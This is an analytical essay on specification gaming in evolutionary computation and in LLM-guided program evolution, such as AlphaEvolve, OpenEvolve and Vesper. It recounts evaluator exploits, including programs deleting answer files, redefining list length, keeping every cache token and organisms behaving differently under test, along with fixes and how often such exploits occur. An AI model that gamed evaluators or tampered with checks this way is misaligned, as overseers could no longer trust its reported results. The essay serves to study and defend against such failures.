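The score did not account for manufacturing errors, and the evolved lens lost its whole advantage once they were included. An error in the thickness of its second piece could alone increase the blur by 1,500%. Thibault and colleagues remark that optical designers discard fragile shapes from experience, and that this judgement is hard to put into numbers. They proposed adding sensitivity to manufacturing errors as an objective, but had not yet done so.

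More recent work leaves some of that judgement to engineers. *Lens-descriptor guided evolutionary algorithm for optimization of complex optical systems* (Kononova and van Stein, 2026) describes a search within tight limits on thickness and spacing for many comparably good designs instead of one, because the alternatives matter for later engineering decisions.

Geophysicists had a similar problem with a score they trusted. To explore for oil, they set off an explosion near the surface and record the echoes from layers of rock. To turn the echoes into a picture, they need the speed of sound at every point underground, so each candidate in the search was a map of speeds. One way to score a map is to simulate the waves it implies and measure the squared difference from the recordings. A faster way, called semblance, uses the map to work out where each echo came from. If the map is right, a reflecting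 layer appears at the same depth in recordings made at different positions, so semblance rewards maps that make the echoes line up.

A correct map makes the echoes line up, but a wrong map can too. Schoenauer and Sebag (2002), in *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification*, report that their first experiments with semblance had "disastrous results". Some of the evolved maps sandwiched very slow rock between very fast layers, which any first-year geophysics student would have rejected. Because the recordings were simulated from a known underground model, the team could also score the correct map, and some absurd maps scored better. The fault was therefore in the objective, not the search. Lehman and colleagues mention only that an expert rejected the layouts, which is much weaker evidence than the comparison with the correct map.

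The squared-difference score didn't have this defect in tests on a coarse grid, but it was too slow for realistic detail. The team therefore alternated the two, with five to ten generations of semblance followed by two to five of squared difference. Maps that did well only on semblance died out in the second phase. After 200 hours of computing, the best results had an average error of about 12%, and less than 5% over three quarters of the area. The method worked without explicit rules about plausible geology because the two scores had different weaknesses, so a map that exploited one was unlikely to do well on the other.

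In seismic history matching, engineers adjust a model of an oil or gas reservoir until its predictions match seismic data. Mitchell and Chassagne write in *Fitness landscape analysis for assisted seismic history matching problems* that, after more than 20 years of research, this process typically reduces the mismatch but often produces models that are inaccurate and not unique.

### Physics that breaks down in unusual cases

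William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like the hollow cage of a buckyball. Lehman and colleagues report that the search scored each arrangement by its energy under the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. It found very low energies by putting every atom at the same point. No real arrangement comes close to this, so presumably nobody had checked what energy the model would give. The physicists patched the model to rule it out, but the next run found very low energies by breaking a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

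In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so the simulator was the remaining possible cause.

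The simulator stored the force in a limited amount of memory, and numbers too large to fit rolled over to zero. (A 16-bit counter, for example, rolls over from 65,535 to 0.) A controller that braked with enormous force could therefore get a perfect score for gentleness. The anecdote doesn't include a fix, but it led to later work on deliberately using evolution to find software bugs.

Karl Sims had similar trouble in the 1990s with simulated creatures built from jointed blocks, each with a small neural network driving its joints. Some of his swimmers reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very fast. His simulator used Euler's method, which moves everything forward in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The mass on a spring shows why this creates energy. If the acceleration is −kx, a step of length h replaces x by x + hv and v by v − hkx.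 Substituting these into the energy E = ½v² + ½kx² gives

$$E_{\text{new}}=(1+kh^2)\,E.$$

The real energy stays constant, but the simulated energy grows at every step, and grows faster for stiffer springs because they oscillate faster. With steps of 0.01 s, a mass that oscillates once a second gains about 48% in energy each second. At five oscillations a second, the energy grows more than 12,000-fold each second. Sims's creatures were more complicated than springs, but errors of this general kind gave extra energy to the ones that twitched quickly.

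Sims's jumpers benefited from another bug, which threw a creature into the air when it touched the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. After he patched these bugs, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The search produced tiny robots whose lowest cells sank into the ground during each long step. The simulator then pushed those cells out with a force that moved the robot along. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator set its time steps.

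### Measures that stand in for a skill

Sims also wanted creatures that could crawl or walk. He scored each by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. If a stiff pole 10 m tall topples without slipping, its centre moves 5 m sideways, so it averages 0.5 m/s over the ten seconds without any limbs. A taller pole scores higher. Some of the creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further. The simulated physics was sound this time, but speed was a poor measure of walking. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the measurement began, so that the energy of a tall starting position no longer helped.

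Peter Krcah, working with a different simulator, tried to evolve creatures that jumped as high as possible. His first score was the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. This score produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and occasionally a tall tower that didn't move. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground, so a tall creature could no longer score well by standing still.

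Some of the new creatures were very tall and scored nearly ten times better. According to Lehman and colleagues, watching them showed that each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot was the block whose height was scored. Krcah's new score ruled out the first unwanted solution, but it still didn't depend on whether the whole body had left the ground.

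### Tests that a broken program can pass

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. The user supplies a set of tests, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. A complete test would also check that the output contained the same numbers as the input. People who write such tests expect a human programmer to read them, and few programmers would think of returning an empty list.

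In another experiment, the score measured the difference between a program's output and the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although inspection showed that they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with the files missing, the test gave every candidate a perfect score. A more careful formula for the difference would not have prevented this, because the candidate had changed the evaluator itself. The researchers needed to store the files where candidates could not delete them.

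In a third project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues report that in all three cases the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. Similar failures occur when language models write the mutations.

Evolved game players can also succeed by exploiting software flaws. In a class tournament at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. For the Atari game Q\*bert, a team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player that triggered an unknown bug and raised the record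 from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. Both results are successes if the goal is to win or to score points, but they are useless as evidence of skill at the game.

### Regularities in the trial

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes. Each network encountered a series of objects and received a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. The researchers changed which objects were poisonous in every generation so that a network could not inherit the answer. But some of the best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensor input. The objects always alternated between food and poison, so a network could get everything right by doing the opposite of what its last reward implied. Shuffling the order solved the problem because alternating was then no better than guessing.

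Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time. To study how they became robust to mutations, he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The isolated test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test.

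Ofria then drew the test inputs at random, as in the normal environment. This helped, but certain tasks sped up an organism's copying, and some organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still gain from them afterward. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the population itself, rather than in a separate test, and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

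Testing on real equipment does not remove such regularities. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a reconfigurable chip, scoring them on how well they told a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and depended on quirks of that chip. It got worse when he disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues count this among the results that exceeded expectations, and as a demonstration it did, but for a manufacturer who wanted thousands of working copies, it would have been a failure like the fragile lens.

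### What the anecdotes can establish

The collection shows that these failures happen in many kinds of project and explains how they happen, but it doesn't measure how often. The editors chose the 27 anecdotes from over 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" selection, and nobody counted the runs that produced no anecdote. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but a large field could supply 90 anecdotes even if only a small fraction of its runs went wrong. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would be better evidence but would still rely on self-reports.

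The published literature has the opposite bias. Researchers conventionally report their final, successful experiments and leave out the bugs they fixed along the way. The lack of such failures in ordinary papers is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

Somebody also had to notice each failure. In many of the anecdotes that was easy, because the score was implausibly good or the result looked absurd. The fragile lens showed neither sign, and it isn't in the collection. The team discovered the problem by running a tolerance analysis, a check that optical engineers use before building a lens. Failures this hard to notice are probably underrepresented, and an evolved formula that fits its data a little too well is more likely to be one of them than to fail as obviously as the 23-metre lens. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to look at their simulated solutions regularly and to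 search for ways to exploit their own scores. Looking at the solutions would have exposed Krcah's somersaulting poles but probably not the fragile lens.

A solution that looks suspicious can also be correct. Babak Hodjat used an evolutionary system on a standard logic problem. Its solutions seemed to have too few rules to work, so the experimenters expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation. When they tested the solution on every possible input, it was right each time, because it used the order in which the system applied its rules.

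Most of the repairs eventually worked, but this too may reflect who sends in a story. The repairs that worked at the first attempt generally removed whatever had made the exploit score well, such as the energy of a tall starting position or the fixed order of food and poison. The physicists' first patch ruled out only the arrangement they had just seen. That may be why it failed, but with so few cases this is only a guess. The physicists gave up after two bad results, while Ofria also had two bad results but succeeded on his third attempt.

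## Run records from systems that evolve programs with language models

GenProg, the program-repair tool that returned empty lists, mutated code blindly. Newer systems use a language model to write the mutations. Several groups have published records of their runs with these systems. The records sometimes show how many runs went wrong, when an exploit appeared and what the score was after a fix.

### How AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve work

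The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. As Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a user gives it a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program and an evaluator that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator.

In each round, the system picks a parent from the better-scoring programs and puts its code into a prompt, along with the problem description and advice from the user. The language model replies with an edit to the code. The system applies the edit, runs the new program through the evaluator and stores it with its score. OpenEvolve is an open-source program that works in much the same way. It keeps several populations and sorts the programs in each into cells, by length and by how much they differ from one another. A new program replaces the one already in its cell only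 if it scores higher.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, such as packing shapes tightly. For most of the problems, they evolved programs that search for a good object, such as a packing, rather than programs that write one down directly. Each program starts from the best object found so far and has a time limit of, say, 100 seconds. Its score is the score of the best object it finds.

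This arrangement makes good use of a slow language model, but it also multiplies the selection pressure on the score. A run may need only thousands of programs, but each can try millions of objects, so the evaluator may have to check billions. If one object in a hundred million wrongly passes a loose check, a run of this size will probably find one.

### Mutations from a model that has learned from code

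A language model has learned from a great deal of code, including tests, and can write exploits that random edits would almost never produce. One mathematician told Bäuerle and colleagues about a program that had defined its own type of list and, for that type, "updated the meaning of length", which Python allows. An evaluator that asks for the length of such a list gets whatever number the program specifies. The exploit works without changing the evaluator's code because the evaluator relies on an object that the program supplied. Copying the result into a plain list before measuring it would prevent this particular exploit.

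Other exploits require no knowledge of testing. One described below only deleted five characters, a change an older system could easily have made by chance. So even when a system uses a language model, its exploits don't necessarily come from the model's knowledge of testing.

### Loose checks in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the setup instead of real solutions. Some loopholes arose because an evaluator checked a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, at only a finite set of points. Others arose from cheap language models whose answers were unreliable. They also found that the search could drift towards stable but trivial solutions, and that avoiding this required a cleverly designed verifier.

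The numerical loophole is easy to reproduce. Suppose an evaluator checks that a function is non-negative at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at every one of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes. If the grid is made finer, the search can still exploit the check with a function that oscillates faster.

A better repair is to restrict the candidates so that a finite check is exact. One of the 67 problems asks how small

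$$\frac{\max_{|t|\le 1/2}\int f(t-x)\,f(x)\,dx}{\left(\int_{-1/4}^{1/4} f(x)\,dx\right)^2}$$

can be for a non-negative function f. Any legal f gives an upper bound on the answer, and a simple formula gives π/2, about 1.571. Before this work, a numerical search over functions that are constant on each of many short intervals had lowered the bound to 1.50992. For such a function, non-negativity means only that each of the listed heights is non-negative. If the intervals have equal width, the integral in the numerator is a chain of straight segments as t varies, so its maximum lies at one of the joints. A computer can check all of them, in exact fractions if necessary, and nothing can hide between the points.

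A proof can cover cases that a score leaves out. A Kakeya set in a p × p × p grid, where p is prime and the arithmetic wraps around at p, contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. Georgiev and colleagues scored each construction by its average size, suitably scaled, over many large values of p. A high score does not guarantee that the construction stays small for the values they left out. They therefore asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, for a formula for the size and a proof, and compared the formula with the computed sizes for several primes. One construction uses p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points whenever p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, which is 53 of the 125 points for p = 5. In one instance they also used AlphaProof, another Google system, to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

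This removes the gap between the tested cases and the rest, but it was not always available. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand. The risk that a proof guards against arose when they asked AlphaEvolve to reproduce a published construction of a related kind. It slightly beat the original by using small tricks that happened to work for small primes.

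### Partial credit

Strict checks can leave the search with no gradual improvements to follow. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the touching cylinders and scored illegal arrangements as minus infinity. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster because it also rewarded near misses.

Near misses can be worthless, however. A mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to slice every edge in a problem with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts through a higher-dimensional space) as possible, and asked the AlphaEvolve team about adding partial scores. The mathematician thought credit for slicing most edges would be natural, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing all of them. In response, the team proposed a high penalty for missed edges.

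The size of the penalty matters. Suppose the score is the number of cuts plus 50 times the fraction of edges missed, and lower is better. Five cuts that miss 1% of the edges score 5.5 and beat six cuts that miss none. The penalty weight has to exceed 100 before the complete solution wins, and it has to be higher still if a candidate can miss less than 1%. Some users instead let the search optimize the lenient score and separately tracked the best result with no violations.

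### What eleven mathematicians reported

Bäuerle and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, gave 11 outside mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose themselves. The researchers interviewed participants after three or four weeks of use and analysed the discussion channel and the logs of every experiment.

Participants described exploits as a frequent failure. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort. Participants responded by running short experiments first, watching how the search raised the score, and restarting with a changed evaluator before starting a run of several days. The evaluator in a successful experiment had therefore often been revised after several failed experiments.

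The interface included an agent that reviewed each setup before launch, using a list of exploit patterns the AlphaEvolve team had already encountered. The researchers say it was effective at identifying common exploits, and users found it helpful. Exploits were still common once the search was running. The list couldn't be expected to cover new exploits, and it was unlikely to include loopholes specific to one mathematical problem. The reviewer probably prevented some wasted runs, but the number is unknown because the study had no comparison group without it. The researchers acknowledge that they have little evidence of how well their tools work.

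### An evaluator that never checked the length of a list

When a language model processes a prompt, it stores a set of numbers for each token (a word or part of one) to avoid recomputing them. For long prompts, this store, called the key-value cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy is a rule for choosing which tokens to drop from the cache. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for such policies. They scored each policy by how well a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did on a benchmark of long prompts after the policy had dropped most of the cache.

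In one set of experiments, researchers made four runs of 500 iterations each. Two of the runs produced policies that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark while supposedly dropping 88% of the tokens. The model scored 95.7 with nothing dropped. Because the scores were suspiciously close, the researchers inspected the tokens and found that both policies had kept all of them.

The cause was a missing slice, `[-k:]`, at the end of one line. The policy scores each token and then calls a function that rearranges the token numbers so that the k highest-scoring come last. With scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7 for tokens 0 to 3 and k = 2, the function can return 2, 0, 3, 1, and the slice keeps the last two, 3 and 1. Without the slice, the policy returns all four. On a 4,096-token prompt, the policy should have kept about 490 tokens, but the evaluator never counted how many it kept.

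The researchers changed the evaluator to require exactly the permitted number of distinct, valid positions and to reject anything else as invalid instead of giving it a low score. They also restored the slice in the two evolved policies and tested them again. The policies' scores fell from 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0. ChunkKV, an existing method designed by hand, scored 69.2, so neither policy improved on it.

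Held-out questions would not have exposed this exploit, because a policy that drops nothing does well on any question. The score of 95.6 already came from the full benchmark, not just the small sample used during the search. Counting the returned tokens took less work and was more effective.

The exploit did not inflate the paper's main result, a policy from a separate run that scored 84.6 with 88% of tokens dropped. But evolution contributed little in that run. At the 83% setting used for the search, the starting policy already scored about 91.2, and 25 iterations added about 0.2. Poudel and colleagues mostly credit the revisions they made to the setup after earlier searches had stalled.

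The exploit recurred in a longer run. At iteration 1,073, the best program was a legitimate policy that scored 90.7. At iteration 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. This program had again lost the slice and kept every token. This time the deleted characters were in a part of the file that comments marked as off limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce those markers, and its default prompt did not mention them to the model. The search did not retain the legitimate policy, so the researchers had to recover it from the records to report it as the run's result.

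Even a valid policy can fit its benchmark too closely. The main policy did very well on the benchmark used to evolve it, which mostly tests finding facts in long prompts. On LongBench-v2, which tests comprehension of long documents, it answered 18.7% of questions correctly, compared with 26.4% for an existing method. Testing on a different benchmark revealed this fault, which a check on the policy's output cannot find because the policy breaks no rule.

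### Schedules that left out the work

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three search strategies, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, by running each 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. One task is to order database transactions so that they finish as soon as possible. The score is 1,000,000/(1 + T), where T is the total time for three workloads of 100 transactions each.

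The evaluator checked that a schedule did not repeat a transaction, but not that it included all of them. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and omitted the other 297, for a T of 46 and a score of 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300, with a T of 227 and a score of 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program omitted about 45 transactions from one workload, but its score of 4,973 looks plausible.

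Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme exploit. A researcher would have had a 5% chance of seeing it in one run and about a 15% chance in three. Oved and colleagues argue that this is a reason to make more runs, since a larger search also tests the evaluator. That seems right if someone then inspects the winning programs. Otherwise, more runs only make it more likely that the exploit is the result.

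The exploit also distorts averages over single runs. AdaEvolve ranks first by that measure, with a mean of 4,766, against 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. But if its two exploiting runs each scored about 21,277, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, and AdaEvolve would rank last without those two. The researchers kept the exploiting programs in their rankings to stay comparable with earlier work, but warn that rankings on this task partly reflect how much work a program leaves out.

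### Noise in the score

The search can also favor programs because of scoring errors that none of them exploits, deliberately or accidentally. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search generated and scored about 2,500 designs, starting from a standard one called an attention probe.

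A probe's error depends partly on the random seed used to train it, so a mediocre design can score well by luck. The researchers believe that much of the early improvement in the search score came from such luck. They report that the evolved probes improved less on the test data than the search curve suggests, but don't say by how much. The final design still had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe, so a good part of the improvement was real. To reduce the noise, they had the evaluator train each design with several random seeds.

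A separate comparison indicates how much selection on their validation data helped. They trained each of ten designs from 100 random starts and chose the start with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical start, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 for the median design, and it slightly raised the test error for one design.

The test also included jailbreaks (prompts disguised to get past a model's safeguards), which the search score had left out. The attention probe missed 2.4% of these, the final evolved probe missed 11.3%, and an earlier design from the same search missed 42%. Differences in the threshold for raising an alarm may explain part of this, but higher miss rates are what one would expect when a search improves its score at the expense of something the score does not measure. The evolved probe's gain on attacks hidden in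 very long prompts was larger than its loss on jailbreaks. It missed 4.8% of those attacks, while the attention probe missed 88%.

In another use of AlphaEvolve, the same team evolved instructions for writing test attacks on the model. Some of the resulting prompts were so long that they crashed the server. The evaluator counted a missing reply as a successful attack, so the search favoured prompts that caused crashes. Counting a missing reply as a failed attack reduced the problem. Kramár and colleagues say that surprising failures like this were common, and recommend starting with a small run and comparing its score with measures that the search does not optimise.

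### A second agent that excludes suspects

An exploit does the most harm when the program containing it becomes a parent, because the offspring inherit it. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built a system called Vesper in which a second agent reviews each scored program and prevents it from becoming a parent if it appears to exploit the evaluator. The task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The researchers tried two OpenAI models to write the programs, with and without the reviewer, and with and without access to a history of past attempts. They ran each configuration twice, with the same token budget for every run.

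| Model writing the programs | History | Reviewer | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | no | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
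| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

Without the reviewer, the stronger model's runs produced scores above ten billion. In a legal packing, the circles' areas, πr², add up to at most 1, so the 26 radii can sum to at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore discarded every score above 3 from the unreviewed runs before comparing them with the rest.

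After that step, the best score with the reviewer tied the best score without it in one of the four comparisons and was worse in the other three. The paper's text states that hack detection helped the stronger model, but the table supports this only if the impossible scores count against the unreviewed runs. Review also uses tokens, and the stronger model's reviewed runs produced about a quarter fewer programs. With two runs of each kind, the small differences in score could easily be chance. For this task, a one-line rule based on geometry did as well as the reviewer. A reviewer might be more useful where nobody can calculate a limit on the true answer, or where an exploit produces a believable score like OpenEvolve's 4,973.

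Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The difference between their two models is large, and the weaker model's unreviewed runs produced no impossible scores, which fits with the reviewer finding no exploits from that model. But they tested only one task and two models from the same developer. The flagged share is an estimate of the true share, since the researchers did not measure how often the reviewer was wrong. The reviewer was GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, which was also the weaker of the two models, so it might have missed exploits in its own programs.

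### Rates that are still missing

Unlike anecdotes, some of these records show how often exploits occurred: in two of four runs in the cache study, two of 40 runs for AdaEvolve's extreme exploit, and 7.8% or 16.6% of programs in Vesper. These figures can't be combined into a general rate because the first two count runs and the Vesper figures count programs, and a single exploit can spread to many programs in one run. All of them also come from tasks where the search found a gap in the evaluator, so they are weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

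Knowing the detectors' error rates would help readers interpret such figures. Researchers could measure these rates by planting known exploits among sound programs, then counting how many exploits the reviewer catches and how many sound programs it rejects. Exploits with believable scores are harder to count. The logs kept by Bäuerle and colleagues might help, since they include the evaluators and candidate programs from all 2,300 experiments. Researchers could re-score a random sample of the winners with stricter evaluators to see how many had won through an unnoticed gap in the original evaluator.

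## Experiments in which the correct equation is known

Researchers who generate data from a formula they chose can check whether a search recovers it. They can also keep the data and the search program fixed and change only the fitness function.

### Adding 100 to the target

*Correlation versus RMSE Loss Functions in Symbolic Regression Tasks* (Haut, Banzhaf and Punch, 2022) recounts a simple example that Maarten Keijzer published in 2003. With squared error as the score, 98% of the genetic programming runs found y = x², but only 16% found y = x² + 100.

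Suppose the correct equation is y = x² + 100 and x runs evenly from −1 to 1. The best constant formula, 100.33, has an RMSE of 0.3 because x² varies so little. The formula x² has an RMSE of 100, and even x² + 99 has an RMSE of 1. A candidate of the form x² + c beats the best constant only if c is within 0.3 of 100. Constants near 100 therefore win the early tournaments, and candidates containing x² tend to die out before one acquires a constant close enough to 100.

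Keijzer's remedy was linear scaling, which fits a scale and an offset to each candidate before scoring it. If the candidate's outputs are $f_i$, the program chooses a and b to minimise the squared error of $a + b f_i$. The solution is the ordinary least-squares line:

$$b=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)(f_i-\bar f)}{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2},\qquad a=\bar y-b\bar f.$$

The mean squared error that remains is

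$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\,(1-r^2),$$

where r is the correlation between the candidate's outputs and the data. The formula x² now has no error at all, with a = 100 and b = 1, so the search only has to find the x².

Var(y) is the same for every candidate, so linear scaling and squared correlation rank formulas in the same order and would pick the same winner in any tournament. Yet Haut and colleagues describe linear scaling as useful in special circumstances and correlation fitness as a perfect solution to Keijzer's problem.

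### RMSE against correlation

Haut and colleagues compared RMSE fitness with correlation fitness followed by a final alignment of scale and offset. Their RMSE runs apparently had no scaling step. They made 100 two-minute runs for each combination of problem, sample size and noise level, and judged both kinds of run by the median RMSE on 200 noise-free test points.

One test problem was εE²/2, the energy density of an electric field. An example run with RMSE as the fitness function stalled at around generation 200. A run with correlation solved the problem by the second generation, because it only had to find ε × E × E and the alignment step supplied the ½.

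They also tried both scores on 100 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, a common set of test problems.

| Data points | Noise | Correlation better | Tied | RMSE better | Solved exactly with correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 38 | 11 | 51 | 21 |
| 20 | none | 82 | 17 | 1 | 41 |
| 200 | none | 81 | 17 | 2 | 46 |
| 3 | 10% | 27 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| 20 | 10% | 78 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
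| 200 | 10% | 79 | 0 | 21 | 0 |

With 20 points or more, correlation does much better than RMSE. With three points it does worse, as expected, because fitting the scale and offset can use up two of the points and leave only one to test the formula's shape. Correlation still solved 21 problems from three points. Haut and colleagues conclude, probably correctly, that such problems are too easy to be worth much attention.

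When the data were noisy, correlation never solved a problem exactly, whereas RMSE solved 13 problems from three points and 17 from 20. The reason is clear from the formula μN. It has no constants, so noise can't distort it once the search with RMSE finds it. With correlation, the alignment step adds two constants and fits them to the noise, which gave a test error of 1.35. RMSE lost its advantage when the researchers put a constant into the formula. With a constant of 50 and the same noise, the error was 3,520 for RMSE and 68 for correlation.

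### The right form with the wrong constants

Another test problem, Korns-8, has five inputs, two of which are irrelevant. The target is

$$y=6.87+29.58\sqrt{x_0x_3x_4}.$$

Haut and colleagues found that, without noise, correlation fitness produced essentially perfect formulas from more than three data points, while RMSE did poorly at every sample size. They also give examples of formulas found with correlation fitness in noisy data.

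| Data points | Noise | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 949.2 + 21.5√(x₀x₃x₄) |
| 200 | 2% | 564.5 + 23.3√(x₀x₃x₄) |
| 200 | 14% | 1,406.4 + 0.133x₀x₃x₄ |

The search found the correct form of the equation with 2,000 points and 20% noise, but the constants were far off. With 200 points and 14% noise, it found the right variables but left out the square root.

The alignment step's sensitivity to noise, to which Haut and colleagues attribute the wrong constants, doesn't seem sufficient to explain them. By their definition, 20% noise changes each output by at most 10% in either direction, and the changes average zero. If the inputs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a least-squares line through 2,000 such points should normally have a slope within 1% of 29.58. The reported slope is 27% too low. At 2% noise, the slope should be even closer to 29.58, but it is still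 21% too low.

The missing square root is also odd. With the same spread of inputs and 14% noise, the correct form should have a squared correlation of about 0.99 with the data, compared with about 0.91 for the plain product. The correct form would have won any tournament between them, so by this calculation the search was at fault rather than the score. Perhaps the noise was larger than the paper describes, or the alignment code had a bug. Either way, I would not use these examples to judge how much noise a correlation-based fitness function can tolerate.

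Which score is better depends on what the practitioner wants from the formula. Correlation fitness suits someone who wants to know the form of a relationship, for example that the output grows with the square root of a product of three inputs. The formula with 949 and 21.5 meets that goal, but it can be badly wrong for someone who needs the output's value, since it gives 949 instead of 6.87 when one of the three inputs is zero. Plain RMSE suits cases in which theory already fixes the scale and offset. For example, a body that has fallen for no time has fallen no distance, so the offset should be zero, but an alignment step fitted to noisy readings would usually add one.

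Haut and colleagues recommend correlation as the first choice for all regression problems, but in their own results its advantage depended on the noise level and the number of points. With 200 points, correlation lost its advantage at about 6% noise on two problems and at about 12% on Korns-8. With 2,000 points, it kept the advantage up to 20% noise, the highest level they tried. They tested only their own program, StackGP, and acknowledge that other programs might behave differently.

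The choice of fitness function probably matters less in programs that tune constants during the search, because tuning also corrects the scale of an equation that has a good form. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the best performers among 25 symbolic regression programs tune their constants.

### Accurate formulas that are not the law

That comparison is the latest version of SRBench, the field's standard benchmark. The original, from 2021, had 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). The new version has 24 data sets, and Aldeia and colleagues ran every program 30 times on each. Twelve of the data sets come from science. Many of these twelve are real measurements, and ten have an accepted law.

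For each data set, the researchers list the formula closest to the accepted one among those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and length. In six of the ten cases with an accepted law, that formula has an R-squared of at least 0.99. By the researchers' count, only one of the ten formulas matches the accepted law, and its R-squared is below 0.99.

| Law | Closest formula found | R-squared |
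|---|---|---|
| Kepler's third law | 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Newton's law of gravitation | 0.34m₁/(0.83m₂ − 0.09/m₁) + 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Leavitt's law (counted as recovered) | −0.94 log P | 0.97 |
| Hubble's law | 0.090 + D | 0.86 |

Kepler's third law states that a planet's period grows as the 3/2 power of a, its distance from the Sun. The formula in the table is an almost perfect fit for the six planets Kepler knew. But because tanh never exceeds 1, the formula cannot give a period as long as 40 years, and Neptune's is 165 years. The formula listed for gravitation omits the distance between the two masses.

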